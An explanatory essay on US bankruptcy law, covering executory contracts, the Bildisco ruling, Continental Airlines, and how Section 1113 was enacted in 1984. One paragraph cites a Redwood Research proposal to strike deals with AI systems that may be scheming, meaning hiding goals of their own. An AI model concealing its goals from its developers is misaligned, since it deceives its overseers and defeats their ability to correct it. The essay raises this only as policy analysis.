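# NLRB v. Bildisco and Section 1113: how US bankruptcy law protects union contracts, and what a similar law for promises to AI systems would need

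## Background: what bankruptcy does to a company's promises

Section 1113 of the US Bankruptcy Code restricts a bankrupt company's power to drop a contract with a labor union. Congress passed it in July 1984, less than five months after the Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Bildisco & Bildisco* that such companies could drop their union contracts fairly easily. Section 1113 is an exception to the ordinary bankruptcy rules, which still cover most other contracts and let a bankrupt company break many of its promises and pay only a fraction of the damage.

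### Chapter 11 and the debtor in possession

A US business that cannot pay its debts usually files for bankruptcy under Chapter 7 or Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. In Chapter 7, a trustee (an outsider who takes charge of the company's property) sells what the company owns and divides the money among its creditors. In Chapter 11, the company and its creditors try to agree on a plan for dividing its value, and the company often keeps operating. Creditors can also gain from Chapter 11, because a factory with trained workers and a full order book may be worth far more running than sold in pieces. In 1984, the U.S. Supreme Court described the purpose of reorganization as preventing liquidation, which would cost jobs and might waste economic resources.

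As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp.* (2017), a Chapter 11 filing has several immediate effects. All the company's property, including its rights under contracts, goes into an "estate", the pool from which creditors will eventually collect. An automatic stay halts lawsuits, foreclosures and other attempts to collect old debts. In most cases the company itself, still run by the same managers, must manage the estate in the creditors' interest. The law calls a company in this role the *debtor in possession*.

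A debtor in possession has nearly all the powers and duties of a trustee. It can run the business day to day and, with the court's approval, borrow new money and hire lawyers and accountants. According to the U.S. Courts' guide *Chapter 11*, judges rarely appoint an outside trustee, though they must do so for causes such as fraud or gross mismanagement. A Justice Department official called the U.S. trustee monitors the case, and a committee of unsecured creditors, ordinarily those with the seven largest claims, can investigate the company and help shape the plan. So the managers who decide whether to break a contract may be the same people who signed it. But they now owe a duty to the creditors as a body, and the other creditors may gain from one contract partner's loss.

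The case can end in three ways. If the company proposes a plan, creditors vote on it if it would reduce their rights, and the court confirms it if it wins enough support and meets the legal requirements. If no plan is possible, the court may convert the case to Chapter 7 or dismiss it. Dismissal returns everyone, as nearly as possible, to where they stood before the filing.

### Keeping a contract or rejecting it

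Most companies enter bankruptcy with many contracts still running. The Bankruptcy Code has a special procedure for an *executory contract*, one on which both sides still have something to perform. A five-year supply contract is executory after two years because the supplier still owes parts and the company still owes payment for them. Once a bank has handed over a loan, only the repayment remains, so the loan is not executory and the bank is simply a creditor.

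A contract of this kind is both an asset and a liability, as the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out in *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019). The company has a right to the other side's future performance and a duty to perform in return. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code (Title 11 of the U.S. Code) lets the company keep or reject the contract, subject to the court's approval.

If the contract is still a good bargain, the company can *assume* it, which means keeping all of it, including the unfavorable clauses. The company must also make good its past defaults, or give adequate assurance that it will do so promptly. It must compensate the other side for money lost through those defaults and give adequate assurance that it will perform from then on. Assumption can therefore be expensive for a company that has fallen behind.

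If the contract is a bad bargain, the company can *reject* it, which means it stops performing. Courts normally decide whether to allow this under the *business judgment test*, deferring to the company's view that rejection will help the estate. The judge does not ask whether the company could have managed without rejection, or weigh the company's gain against the other side's loss.

Cosetti and Kirshenbaum (1988), in *Rejecting Collective Bargaining Agreements Under Section 1113 of the Bankruptcy Code*, called this the normal test for executory contracts. Cosetti was then the chief bankruptcy judge in western Pennsylvania. Bankruptcy judges approve rejections so routinely that when the Supreme Court described the approval in *Mission Product*, it added the words "per usual".

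The timing rules also favor the company. In Chapter 11, it can delay the choice until the court confirms a plan, unless the other side persuades the judge to set an earlier deadline. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, the trustee has 60 days to decide on most contracts, and if the trustee does nothing, the contract is rejected. While the company decides, the other side generally cannot cancel because of the bankruptcy, even if the contract expressly allows cancellation when the company becomes insolvent. There are exceptions, including contracts to lend the company money. If the company keeps taking goods or services in the meantime, it must pay their reasonable value.

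Rejecting a contract in bankruptcy breaches it but does not cancel it. In *Mission Product*, a sportswear maker called Tempnology had licensed its "Coolcore" trademarks to another firm, Mission. Tempnology filed for Chapter 11, rejected the license, and argued that Mission could no longer use the marks. The Court held that Tempnology could stop performing its own obligations but that Mission kept its right to the marks. A licensor that breaches a license outside bankruptcy does not take back the rights it has already granted, and the Court applied the same rule inside bankruptcy.

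That helps a partner who already holds something of value, such as a license. It does much less for a partner who was counting on the company's future performance, because that partner is left with only a claim for damages. The Code dates the breach to just before the bankruptcy filing, even if the company rejects the contract a year later. The claim therefore joins the company's old debts, whose holders, in the Court's words, "may receive only cents on the dollar".

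### Who gets paid first

How much a claim is worth depends mostly on when it gets paid. Creditors with collateral are paid first, up to the proceeds of that collateral. Among claims without collateral, *administrative expenses*, the costs of running the bankruptcy case and operating the business during it, are paid first or nearly first. Certain wages, benefit contributions and taxes from before the filing are next, followed by *general unsecured claims*, which have neither collateral nor priority. Shareholders are last and get nothing until everyone ahead of them has been paid in full.

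Suppose a manufacturer has agreed to buy parts from a supplier for another two years. The manufacturer then files under Chapter 11 and rejects the contract, and the court values the supplier's loss at $1 million. The supplier has a general unsecured claim for that amount. If the plan pays such claims 10 cents on the dollar, the supplier gets $100,000 and loses the other $900,000.

The result is very different if the $1 million is an administrative expense. Suppose it is the price of parts that the supplier delivered after the filing and that the manufacturer needed to keep its assembly line moving. Under Title 11, the actual and necessary costs of preserving the estate are administrative expenses. DailyDAC, a publication on financially distressed businesses, notes that a court may not confirm a Chapter 11 plan unless the plan provides for paying these expenses in full when it takes effect.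 The supplier gets the full $1 million because a debt of the same size now ranks higher.

A single claim can also fall partly into each class. Administrative expenses include the value of goods the company received in the ordinary course of business during the 20 days before it filed. If $200,000 of the supplier's $1 million is for parts delivered in those 20 days, the supplier collects the $200,000 in full and 10 percent of the remaining $800,000, for a total of $280,000.

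Claims are ranked this way because few suppliers would ship to a bankrupt company, and few employees would stay, if new bills ranked as low as old ones. But priority for one creditor costs the others money. In the second version of the example, the supplier's extra $900,000 comes out of what the manufacturer could have paid to lower-ranked creditors or put into the business. And if the reorganization fails and the money runs out, even holders of administrative claims may not be paid in full.

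Workers' pay for work done after the filing is an administrative expense. Title 11 also gives each worker priority over general unsecured creditors for wages earned in the 180 days before the filing, but only up to a cap. The cap is $10,000 in the text of the statute and rises with periodic adjustments. Anything above it is an ordinary unsecured claim.

*Jevic* shows how firmly the courts hold to the order of payment. Jevic, a trucking company, told its drivers just before it filed for bankruptcy that they would lose their jobs, although the law required 60 days' notice. The drivers won a judgment that they valued at $12.4 million, of which about $8.3 million ranked as priority wages. Other parties to the case then agreed on a settlement that skipped the drivers and paid general unsecured creditors, who ranked below them. The bankruptcy judge approved it, reasoning that unsecured creditors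 had no realistic prospect of doing better without it. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a judge may not end a Chapter 11 case with payments that skip a class of creditors without its consent.

### Union contracts and the two labor statutes

A *collective bargaining agreement* is a contract between an employer and a union that sets pay, benefits and work rules for a group of workers, usually for several years. It may also set the order of layoffs, how seniority builds up, and what happens when a worker disputes a dismissal. The Supreme Court has referred to the "law of the shop" that such a contract creates. Unlike a parts order, the agreement governs daily life at work. It is an executory contract because both the employer and the union have obligations under it until it expires.

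Under US labor law, once a majority of the workers in a group choose a union, that union bargains for the whole group, including those who voted against it. The employer may not bypass the union by making separate deals with individual workers on the same subjects. The idea is that one worker has little power to refuse a large company's terms, while all the workers together can threaten to strike. This arrangement is convenient for a company in bankruptcy because the union can accept a pay cut on behalf of thousands of people, but the union can also call them out on strike if the company imposes one.

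Rejection also affects workers differently from most suppliers. A supplier can spread its risk over many customers, but an employee normally has one employer, and years of seniority are worth little anywhere else. Some of these losses are hard to value, but the bankruptcy court has to estimate them for workers to have a claim for them.

Two federal statutes govern these contracts, depending on the industry. The National Labor Relations Act covers most private employers. It requires an employer to bargain in good faith with its workers' union over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, but neither side has to agree to anything. While a contract is in force, a party that wants to change or end it must give 60 days' written notice, offer to meet, and notify federal mediators. It must also keep to the existing terms in the meantime, and the other side does not have to discuss a change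 that would take effect before the contract allows one. The National Labor Relations Board, the "NLRB" in *NLRB v. Bildisco*, is the federal agency that hears complaints that an employer has broken these rules.

The Railway Labor Act covers railroads and, since 1936, airlines. Changing a union contract under the Act starts with a formal notice and can involve long talks and federal mediation. Under Section 1167 of the Bankruptcy Code, the court and the trustee can change the pay or working conditions in a railroad's union contract only through this procedure. That section is in a part of Chapter 11 that applies only to railroads, so airlines do not get the same protection in bankruptcy. This is why airlines appear so often in the history of Section 1113.

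Under labor law, an employer may not change a union contract midway without the union's agreement, but the general rule of bankruptcy law allows a company to reject any executory contract that burdens it. Congress has limited this rule to protect some other contract partners. If a bankrupt landlord rejects a lease, for instance, the tenant can stay and keep paying rent, and if a bankrupt patent owner rejects a license, many licensees can keep using the patent. In *Mission Product*, the Supreme Court observed that Congress had added these provisions at different times, each for a particular problem, and often to correct a court ruling. Congress likewise enacted Section 1113 in response to a court ruling.

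Developers may also come to make promises to AI systems, and a comparable problem could arise. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, proposes that developers pay for the cooperation of AI systems that may be hiding goals of their own. A developer can go bankrupt before keeping its side of such a deal, and an AI system, which is not a legal person, could not even file a claim and collect 10 cents on the dollar, as the supplier could. Congress shielded one class of promise, union contracts, from ordinary rejection. What would a law have to contain to do the same for promises to AI systems?

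## The Bildisco decision

The ruling that led to Section 1113 concerned Bildisco & Bildisco, a small New Jersey partnership that distributed building supplies. Local 408 of the Teamsters union represented 40 to 45 percent of its workers, under a three-year contract that ran to April 30, 1982. The contract stated that it would bind both sides and their successors even in bankruptcy. *Rejection of Collective Bargaining Agreements in Bankruptcy Proceedings* (McLernon, 1975) describes a 1935 case in which a New York court refused to let a trustee reject a union contract because the employer had promised not to reject it in a reorganization. But none of the courts that heard Bildisco's case treated the clause in its contract as a bar to rejection.

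According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Bildisco began missing payments in January 1980. It failed to pay health and pension benefits and did not hand over union dues that it had withheld from workers' pay. It filed under Chapter 11 on April 14, and in May it refused to pay a wage increase that the contract required. Only in December did it ask the bankruptcy court for permission to reject the contract. (The opinion of the federal appeals court for the region, the Third Circuit's *In re Bildisco* (1982), gives the date as January 5, 1981.)

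The only witness at the hearing, a partner named Sal Valente, said that creditors were concerned about the "union situation" and that dropping the contract would save about $100,000 in 1981. The contract had covered 18 workers on the day of the filing, but only three remained by the hearing, so the claimed saving was more than $33,000 for each of them. The union cross-examined Valente but called no witnesses. On January 15 the judge approved the rejection without naming the test he had used, and gave the union 30 days to file a claim for damages.

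Meanwhile the union had complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Bildisco had changed the contract on its own, which would be an *unfair labor practice*, or conduct that the National Labor Relations Act forbids. Bildisco missed the deadline for answering, and in April 1981 the Board ruled against it without a trial. The Board ordered Bildisco to pay what it owed, with interest, and to honor the contract, although the bankruptcy judge had released the company from it three months earlier.

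The Third Circuit heard both cases together. It told the bankruptcy court to reconsider the rejection under a stricter test, and it refused to enforce the Board's order. On review, the Supreme Court had to decide how hard it should be to reject a union contract, and whether a company could change the contract before a judge had ruled on the rejection.

### Three tests for rejection

No one before the Supreme Court argued for the business judgment test. Even Bildisco's lawyer, Jack Zackin, described how weak it was, according to the Court's transcript of the oral argument, *National Labor Relations Board v. Bildisco and Bildisco* (1983). He said a company can nearly always show that rejecting a contract would benefit it, because otherwise it would not ask to. The dispute was over how much stricter the test for union contracts should be. Two 1975 rulings gave different answers, though both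 came from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

The balancing test came from the Second Circuit's *Shopmen's Local Union No. 455 v. Kevin Steel Products, Inc.* (1975). The union represented about 15 Kevin Steel workers. The company had refused to sign a new contract, and the Board had ordered it to sign. A bankruptcy judge then let the company reject that contract. The Second Circuit held that a judge could allow this, but not merely because it would improve the company's finances. The judge had to weigh the interests on both sides, because workers could lose seniority, pension rights and other benefits and, under the law of the time, might have no claim for compensation. Other creditors could then gain at the workers' expense.

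Five weeks later, another Second Circuit panel went further in *Brotherhood of Railway, Airline and Steamship Clerks v. REA Express, Inc.* (1975). REA shipped express freight by land and air, and its two union contracts covered about 6,600 of its 7,600 workers. The contracts made it slow and expensive to close or merge facilities, and REA said it needed to do so immediately to survive. The panel held that a court should allow rejection only as the lesser of two evils, when the company would otherwise collapse and the workers would lose their jobs.

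For several years, few people noticed the difference between the two rulings. McLernon treated them as a single approach, under which a company could reject a union contract only if it needed to in order to stay in business. The Third Circuit separated them in Bildisco's case and rejected the collapse test for two reasons. First, a judge may be unable to predict whether a reorganization will succeed until very late in the case. Second, the test puts the survival of the contract ahead of whether the workers will have jobs at all. The Eleventh Circuit (1983) quoted both reasons with approval the following year.

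Another difficulty is that the collapse test works best when the union contract is the company's only serious problem, which is probably rare. In the Eleventh Circuit's own case, Brada Miller, a trucking company, needed $102,000 a day to break even and was taking in less than $35,000. Its union contracts cost about $32,000 a day. Without them, the company would still have been spending $70,000 a day, twice its income. A lower court found that Brada Miller would probably have collapsed without rejecting the contracts, but on these figures it might well have collapsed even after rejecting them.

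### Why the Court chose the balancing test

The Board's lawyer, Lawrence Wallace, defended the collapse test partly by arguing that bankruptcy judges were competent to apply it. They know how to assess whether a business can survive, but are less well placed to decide whether different wages would be fairer than those the two sides had negotiated, or whether a wage cut would provoke a strike. Wallace also thought workers would be more likely to accept a judge's decision if they could see that their contract had no chance of surviving anyway.

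These were reasonable objections to balancing, but the alternative, the collapse test, had an awkward consequence. Zackin was asked from the bench about a company that could survive by rejecting ten other contracts while still paying union wages. He replied that the test would require the company to do so, at the expense of creditors, shareholders and non-union workers.

All nine justices chose the balancing test. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, held that Section 365 covers union contracts like other executory contracts. The Eleventh Circuit had further supported this reading by reasoning that Congress had protected railroad labor contracts by name, so it knew how to protect other union contracts and had not done so. Rehnquist still required the company to show more than business judgment because of the special nature of a union contract.

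Rehnquist declined to adopt the stricter test from *REA Express*. The Board had argued that Congress knew of that ruling when it wrote the Bankruptcy Code in 1978 and must have meant to adopt it. Rehnquist answered that Congress had two competing rulings to choose from and gave no sign of preferring the stricter one. He also objected that the collapse test would make the decision depend on a single question, when a reorganization involves many competing interests.

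Under the Court's test, a company had to show that the contract burdened the estate and that the balance of the equities favored rejection. The judge had to consider how likely liquidation was without rejection and what its consequences would be, how much creditors would lose if the contract stayed in force, and how rejection would affect the workers. The kind of hardship mattered as well as the amount. A bank's loss on a loan, for instance, differs in kind from a worker's loss of 20 years of seniority. The judge also had to give reasons on the record, whereas Bildisco's bankruptcy judge had not named a test.

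In this balancing test, Rehnquist told judges to consider fairness only as it related to the success of the reorganization, which seems to leave little room for hardship to workers as a reason in itself. He also acknowledged that the inquiry would be speculative and gave judges great latitude over the evidence, so a union would have had trouble predicting how a particular judge would rule.

Before ruling, the judge also had to be satisfied that reasonable efforts had been made to negotiate a voluntary change, and that talks were unlikely to produce a prompt and satisfactory solution. The union's lawyer, James Zazzali, argued that a company should have to go further and bargain to *impasse*, the point at which more talks would be fruitless, before it could ask to reject the contract. He said the two sides might reach impasse in two weeks, two days or two hours. A justice replied that it could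 also take six months or two years. The Court refused to require impasse. Even the justices who dissented on the other issue agreed, because a bankrupt company may need a quick decision and a bankruptcy judge has no expertise in recognizing an impasse.

### Changing the contract before a judge has ruled

The Court divided 5 to 4 on what a company could do between filing for bankruptcy and getting the court's permission to reject its union contract. Bildisco had stopped making payments the contract required. Section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act contains the rule against changing a union contract midway.

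The Third Circuit had excused this on the theory that a debtor in possession is a "new entity" that never signed the old contract. The Eleventh Circuit had pointed out that a company that was not a party to a contract would not need a court's permission to reject it. The Supreme Court abandoned the theory but reached the same result on different grounds.

Rehnquist started from the general rules for executory contracts. Under those rules, a company can put off deciding whether to assume or reject a contract until the court confirms a plan, and a rejection counts as a breach from before the filing. While the company is deciding, the other side cannot sue to enforce the contract and can recover money only by filing a claim in the bankruptcy case. In the meantime, the company owes its employees the reasonable value of their work, which may differ from the contract wage. Rehnquist concluded that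 a union contract is not enforceable from the day of the filing until the company formally assumes it.

Rehnquist then applied this conclusion to labor law. If the Board penalized Bildisco for departing from the contract, it would in practice be enforcing a contract that bankruptcy law had made unenforceable. In his view, the bankruptcy filing, rather than the employer, had changed the contract by operation of law, so Section 8(d) did not apply. A company could therefore cut wages the day after it filed without committing an unfair labor practice. It still had to bargain with the union over new terms, but it did not have to keep paying the old wages during the negotiations.

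The purpose was to give the company "some flexibility and breathing space". Rehnquist thought that if the old terms stayed in force until a judge ruled, the company would lose most or all of the benefit of being able to ask for rejection. Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices Lewis Powell, John Paul Stevens and Sandra Day O'Connor joined this part of the opinion.

### Justice Brennan's dissent

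Justice William Brennan, joined by Justices Byron White, Thurgood Marshall and Harry Blackmun, accepted the balancing test but thought the contract should bind the company until a judge approved rejecting it.

Brennan began with the wording of Section 8(d), which applies when a union contract is "in effect". The majority had asked instead whether the contract was enforceable, a word that does not appear there. Brennan argued that a contract can be in effect while its enforcement is on hold, because it still affects what the company owes. If the company later assumed the contract, it would owe full contract wages back to the date of filing. If it rejected the contract, the workers would have a claim for what the contract had promised them, including for the months after the filing. Courts would also often use the contract wage to measure the reasonable value of work done before the company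 decided.

The majority also agreed that a bankrupt company is still an employer with a duty to bargain. Section 8(d) is part of the definition of that duty, so Brennan saw no basis for keeping the duty without applying Section 8(d).

Brennan next considered the purpose of the rule, which is to prevent strikes and other economic warfare. A sudden wage cut threatens labor peace as much the day after a filing as the day before. Wilson Foods filed in April 1983, cut wages by 40 to 50 percent three days later, and faced a strike in early June. Continental Airlines filed that September and immediately cut wages by 45 to 50 percent, and its pilots and flight attendants were on strike by early October. Brennan thought that strikes like these could easily harm a reorganization more than the wage cuts helped it.

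Brennan then considered whether obeying Section 8(d) would damage reorganizations so badly that Congress could not have intended it, and concluded that it would not. A company that could not afford its contract could ask the judge to reject it, and under the Court's new test it should succeed. He understood the majority to worry that the cost of full wages would rush companies into rejecting contracts worth keeping. But the Code already allowed the other party to a contract to request an early deadline for that decision, so Congress had never promised companies unlimited time. And a company that rejected its union contract too hastily could probably negotiate another at least as favorable to itself, because the union's members would lose their jobs if the business failed.

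Bildisco's history supports Brennan. The company waited about eight months to ask for rejection and got it within weeks, so it hardly needed protection from a slow court. His argument is weaker for a company running out of cash. He acknowledged that the cost of keeping to the contract would rank as an administrative expense. A hearing three weeks away does not help a business that cannot meet Friday's payroll, and Brennan offered no quicker relief. But that is a reason for an emergency procedure, not for letting every company in Chapter 11 disregard its union contract from the day it files.

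Brennan also accused the majority of inconsistency, because it had tried to accommodate both labor and bankruptcy law in choosing the test for rejection but had considered only bankruptcy law on interim changes. Rehnquist answered that labor policy protects the process of negotiation and does not impose particular results. This is not very convincing, since Section 8(d) is largely about process. It requires the parties to give notice, negotiate, and leave the terms alone while they do.

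### Acting first and asking later

For unions, the 5-to-4 ruling mattered more in practice than the unanimous one. The balancing test and the requirement to try to negotiate applied only when a company asked a judge to approve rejection. A company could now cut pay on the day it filed for bankruptcy and make that request months later. By then, many of the workers whose interests the judge had to weigh might be gone, as 15 of Bildisco's 18 were. Zackin told the justices that Bildisco had since reorganized and moved from wholesaling into manufacturing. According to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, it had ten employees in October 1983, only one of whom did work that a union member would have done.

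When Brada Miller filed for bankruptcy in August 1980, it asked the court for permission to reject its union contracts and at the same time told its terminal managers that it had rejected them. The managers offered drivers individual contracts, and union members who refused got no more work. The bankruptcy court approved the rejection four days after the filing without hearing from the unions, withdrew its approval when they objected, and did not approve the rejection again until late December. By then the Board had issued complaints against the company. After *Bildisco*, the Board could still act against a company that refused to bargain, but it could no longer enforce the contract's terms for the months between the filing and the court's approval.

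Workers had some remedies, but they were slow or risky. Zackin conceded that employees could claim the difference between their actual pay and the reasonable value of their work, with top priority. But he proposed to measure that value by local industry rates, and said the union contract might be a poor guide once the employer's finances had deteriorated. Workers would take the pay cut immediately and argue afterward about how much they could recover. They could also strike, but that might put their employer out of business. Later in 1984, as *Rejection of Collective Bargaining Agreements in Chapter 11* notes, Congress overturned the ruling on interim changes but kept the balancing of the equities in the new law.

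## How Congress replaced the ruling in 1984

Members of Congress were hearing complaints about bankruptcy and union contracts months before the Supreme Court decided *Bildisco*. Most came from airline workers, who complained most about Continental Airlines.

### Continental's bankruptcy

Before Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, an airline could cover higher wages by raising fares. Afterward, new airlines, most of them without unions, began to compete on price. Labor made up 37 percent of the established airlines' costs and 18 percent of the newcomers', according to EBSCO's *Continental Airlines Declares Bankruptcy*. Continental had lost money every year since 1979, and its mechanics went on strike in August 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *Continental Airlines files for voluntary bankruptcy* (1983) reported that the company wanted to save $150 million a year on labor but could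 not agree on terms with its pilots and flight attendants. Union sources said the pilots had offered to give up $60 million and the flight attendants $40 million, which would leave the two sides $50 million apart if the figures are comparable.

Continental filed under Chapter 11 on September 24. Time's *Bitter, Deadly Dogfights* reported that the airline then fired all 12,000 of its employees, invited 4,000 back at about half their old pay, and within 54 hours was flying again to 25 of the 78 cities it had served. Senior pilots who had averaged $83,000 a year could return for $43,000. Pay for experienced flight attendants fell from $35,700 to $15,000, a cut of 58 percent, and pay for senior mechanics fell from $33,280 to $20,800. The chairman, Frank Lorenzo, reduced his own salary from $267,000 to $43,000.

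Continental had already announced the new pay when it asked the bankruptcy court for permission to reject its union contracts, three days after filing for bankruptcy. The pilots and flight attendants joined the mechanics' strike. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Continental’s Attendants, Mechanics Call Off Strike*, at least half of the 2,600 flight attendants had gone back to work by the time their union called off its strike in 1985.

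Continental had a case for lower wages. One of its pilots, Paul Eckel, admitted to Time that the wage structure was inflated, but said there was a right way and a wrong way to correct it. The bankruptcy court later found, in *In re Continental Airlines*, that the airline would have run out of money without large concessions from the flight attendants, so Continental might well have won permission to change their contract even under a strict test. The unions' stronger complaint was that Continental had halved people's pay before any judge had looked at the evidence.

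In the autumn of 1983, six airline unions told subcommittees of the House Education and Labor Committee that employers were misusing bankruptcy law, according to the Third Circuit's *Wheeling-Pittsburgh Steel Corporation v. United Steelworkers of America* (1986), which gives a detailed history of Section 1113. Several members of Congress worried that companies had found a "new collective bargaining weapon". The subject came up in the House again on February 6, 1984, two weeks before the *Bildisco* ruling. The Congressional Record's index entry *Bankruptcy* (1984) lists a statement from the pilots' union that day, and a press release in which Continental's pilots warned travelers to think twice before flying the "New Continental".

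### Why Congress had to pass a bankruptcy bill

The ruling on February 22 infuriated the unions. William Winpisinger, president of the Machinists union, called it "the most outrageous goddamned thing I ever heard" (Hermann and Neff, *Rush to Judgment*, 1985). Labor had lost other cases in those years without getting a new statute within five months, but this time Congress urgently needed to pass a bankruptcy bill for a different reason.

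When Congress wrote the Bankruptcy Code in 1978, it gave bankruptcy judges wide powers but not the life tenure that the Constitution guarantees to other federal judges. In *Northern Pipeline Construction Co. v. Marathon Pipe Line Co.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that judges without life tenure could not decide certain state-law claims, such as a bankrupt company's suit for breach of contract. Such claims are common in bankruptcy cases. The Court delayed the effect of its decision until October 1982 to give Congress time to respond, according to *A Guide to the Bankruptcy Amendments and Federal Judgeship Act of 1984*.

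Congress missed that date, so the bankruptcy courts kept working under an interim rule due to expire on March 31, 1984, less than six weeks after the *Bildisco* ruling. If the rule expired without a replacement, the judges' authority over thousands of pending cases would be in doubt.

This gave the unions a strong bargaining position. The Republican Senate could have let a separate bill about labor contracts die. But lenders, companies and judges all needed the courts bill, so labor's allies could refuse to let it pass without a clause on union contracts. Ehrenwerth and Lally-Green (1985), in *The New Bankruptcy Procedures for Rejection of Collective-Bargaining Agreements*, described organized labor as stalling a bill that Congress had been about to act on.

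Opponents wanted to keep the two subjects separate. In March, the conservative Heritage Foundation argued in *Go Slow on Amending H.R.3* that union contracts already had special protection. A company that set one aside had to defend the decision in court and could owe back wages if it had acted in bad faith or without enough economic justification. But workers would have had to live on the reduced pay until the court ruled.

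### Three standards

Peter Rodino, a New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, introduced H.R. 4908 on the day of the ruling. He objected that the Court's balancing test gave "no special weight to collective bargaining interests". His bill would have written the stricter collapse test from *REA Express* into the Bankruptcy Code.

After several weeks of negotiation, Rodino put the same standard into a larger bill, H.R. 5174, which also dealt with the bankruptcy courts, consumer debts and failed grain elevators. He introduced it on March 19, and the House passed it on March 21. Hermann and Neff noted that the House held no hearings on the bill and took no separate vote on its labor clause. Members voted separately on how to appoint bankruptcy judges, dividing 251 to 160, according to *98th Congress > House > Vote 542* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

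The Senate would not accept Rodino's standard, and Congress had to keep extending the life of the bankruptcy courts while the two houses argued. On May 21 Strom Thurmond, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, proposed keeping the Supreme Court's test. The next day another Republican, Bob Packwood, offered a substitute that the unions supported. He took his approach from Vern Countryman, a Harvard law professor who thought courts should allow rejection "only in extraordinary cases".

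The table compares the three standards with the final law, using quotations from the Third Circuit's history.

| Text | Standard | Where the wording came from |
|---|---|---|
| Rodino's bills, February and March | Without rejection, "any financial reorganization of the debtor will fail" and the workers' jobs "will be lost" | *REA Express* |
| Thurmond's amendment, May 21 | "the inability to reach an agreement threatens to impede the success" of the reorganization | *Bildisco* |
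| Packwood's amendment, May 22 | The company may propose only "the minimum modifications" to benefits and protections "that would permit the reorganization" | Packwood, following Countryman's approach |
| Section 1113, June 29 | The company may propose only "necessary modifications", ones "necessary to permit the reorganization of the debtor" | The conference committee's revision of Packwood's text |

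Suppose a company pays its workers $20 an hour and could reorganize at $18, but its creditors would like it to pay $15. Rodino's standard would require the company to prove that it would fail at $20, but once it did, the standard itself would not limit how far it could cut wages. Under Thurmond's standard, the company could propose $15, and if the union refused, a judge would decide whether the deadlock threatened the reorganization and then weigh the interests on each side. Packwood's standard would let the company cut wages only to $18, because that is the smallest cut that would work. Rodino and Thurmond were mainly concerned with when a company could escape its contract, while Packwood also wanted to limit what it could ask the union to accept.

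Some observers doubted that the wording of the test would matter. James White, a law professor, predicted that as long as judges had the power to approve rejection, they would do so "almost without regard to the test proposed". If White was right, workers would gain more from rules about what a company had to do before going to the judge, such as making an offer and sharing its financial figures. Packwood's amendment and Rodino's larger bill both included such steps.

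### The compromise

The Senate still had not settled the issue in June. On June 6 the majority leader, Howard Baker, told senators that Packwood's amendment was the next question before them but that absences might prevent much useful debate, according to the Congressional Record (1984). On June 19, the day before the latest extension for the bankruptcy courts ran out, the Senate avoided choosing between Thurmond's and Packwood's proposals by passing a bill with no labor clause. That left the decision to a conference committee, a group of members from both houses who negotiate a single text.

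Two House members, Bruce Morrison and William Hughes, supplied the compromise language. It kept Packwood's idea of limiting what the company could propose, but replaced "minimum" with "necessary", which it used twice. It dropped Rodino's wording about lost jobs. The balancing test that Thurmond had defended remained as a further condition, but the balance now had to "clearly" favor rejection, a word that was not in the Supreme Court's version.

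The committee also reversed the Court's 5-to-4 ruling on interim changes. Under the new law, a union contract stayed in force until a judge allowed the company to change or reject it, although the company could ask for temporary relief in an emergency. The two sides had disagreed less about this than about the standard for rejection. Even Thurmond's amendment would have made a company wait 30 days after asking the court before dropping the contract.

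Thurmond told the Senate on June 29 that he accepted the result because there would have been no bankruptcy bill without "a labor provision acceptable to organized labor". He described the new procedures and standard as "essentially the same" as Packwood's. Packwood was pleased that the conferees had adopted his approach "for the most part". Both houses passed the bill that day, the House by 394 to 0, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 770* (1984). The unanimous vote is poor evidence of support for the labor clause, because the same bill rescued the bankruptcy courts, created 85 federal judgeships and stopped drunk drivers from using bankruptcy to escape damages they owed.

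President Ronald Reagan signed the bill on July 10. The new section applied only to bankruptcies filed after it became law, as Ehrenwerth and Lally-Green pointed out, so it did not help the workers at Continental. A judge had approved Continental's rejection of its mechanics' contracts on June 27, two days before Congress passed the bill and nine months after the airline had cut the mechanics' pay.

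### What the haste cost

One critic, quoted by Hermann and Neff, complained that the House had reversed a unanimous Supreme Court "without even a transparent appearance of deliberation". That was a fair criticism of the House vote in March. The final law was less of a rebuke, because it fully reversed only the part of the ruling on which the justices had been divided. White thought it unfortunate that *Bildisco* had become "a pawn in the bankruptcy jurisdiction game" after Congress had wasted two years failing to fix the courts, and his complaint applies to the final law as well.

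The lasting damage was that judges had little record to help them interpret the law. When a statute is unclear, courts often turn to the report of the committee that wrote it. Section 1113 had no committee report explaining the labor clause, and the conference report came without the usual joint statement of what the negotiators meant. The law also did not define "necessary", the word on which the whole compromise depended. Among the smaller gaps, Hermann and Neff noticed that the law requires the company to meet with the union but omits this duty from the list of things a judge must find before approving rejection.

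A slower process would probably have left some account of what the negotiators thought they had agreed on. It still might not have produced a definition of "necessary". The word may have been attractive because senators who disagreed about "minimum" could all vote for it.

Judges had to rely on speeches from the last day of debate, which differed slightly. Morrison said a company could propose only changes that "must be accomplished if the reorganization is to succeed". Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan spoke of changes that would "enable the employer to continue operating". Reagan said in a signing statement published by the American Presidency Project (1984) that courts would review "whether rejection is necessary", although the law applies "necessary" to the changes the company proposes.

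These differences could decide a case. A company might be able to pay full wages for another year but unable to persuade lenders to finance its recovery unless it cuts wages now. On Moynihan's description the cut looks unnecessary, since the company can keep operating without it, while on Morrison's it may well qualify. The change from "minimum" to "necessary" is just as hard to interpret. A union could cite Thurmond's remark that the standard was essentially Packwood's, and a company could reply that the conferees knew Packwood's word and chose another. Within three years, federal appeals courts had disagreed about how strict "necessary" was.

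## How Section 1113 works, step by step

Section 1113 sets other conditions besides necessity. Most of the statute concerns procedure, and a company that gets the procedure wrong can lose even when the judge agrees that it has to cut its labor costs.

Section 1113 of the Bankruptcy Code, *Rejection of collective bargaining agreements*, has six subsections, and the last one applies first. Subsection (f) bars a company from ending or altering any part of a union contract on its own before it has complied with the rest of the section, whatever other parts of the Code might seem to allow. A company therefore still owes contract wages the day after it files for bankruptcy. This rule reverses the 5-to-4 holding in *Bildisco*, and Congress has not changed its wording since 1984.

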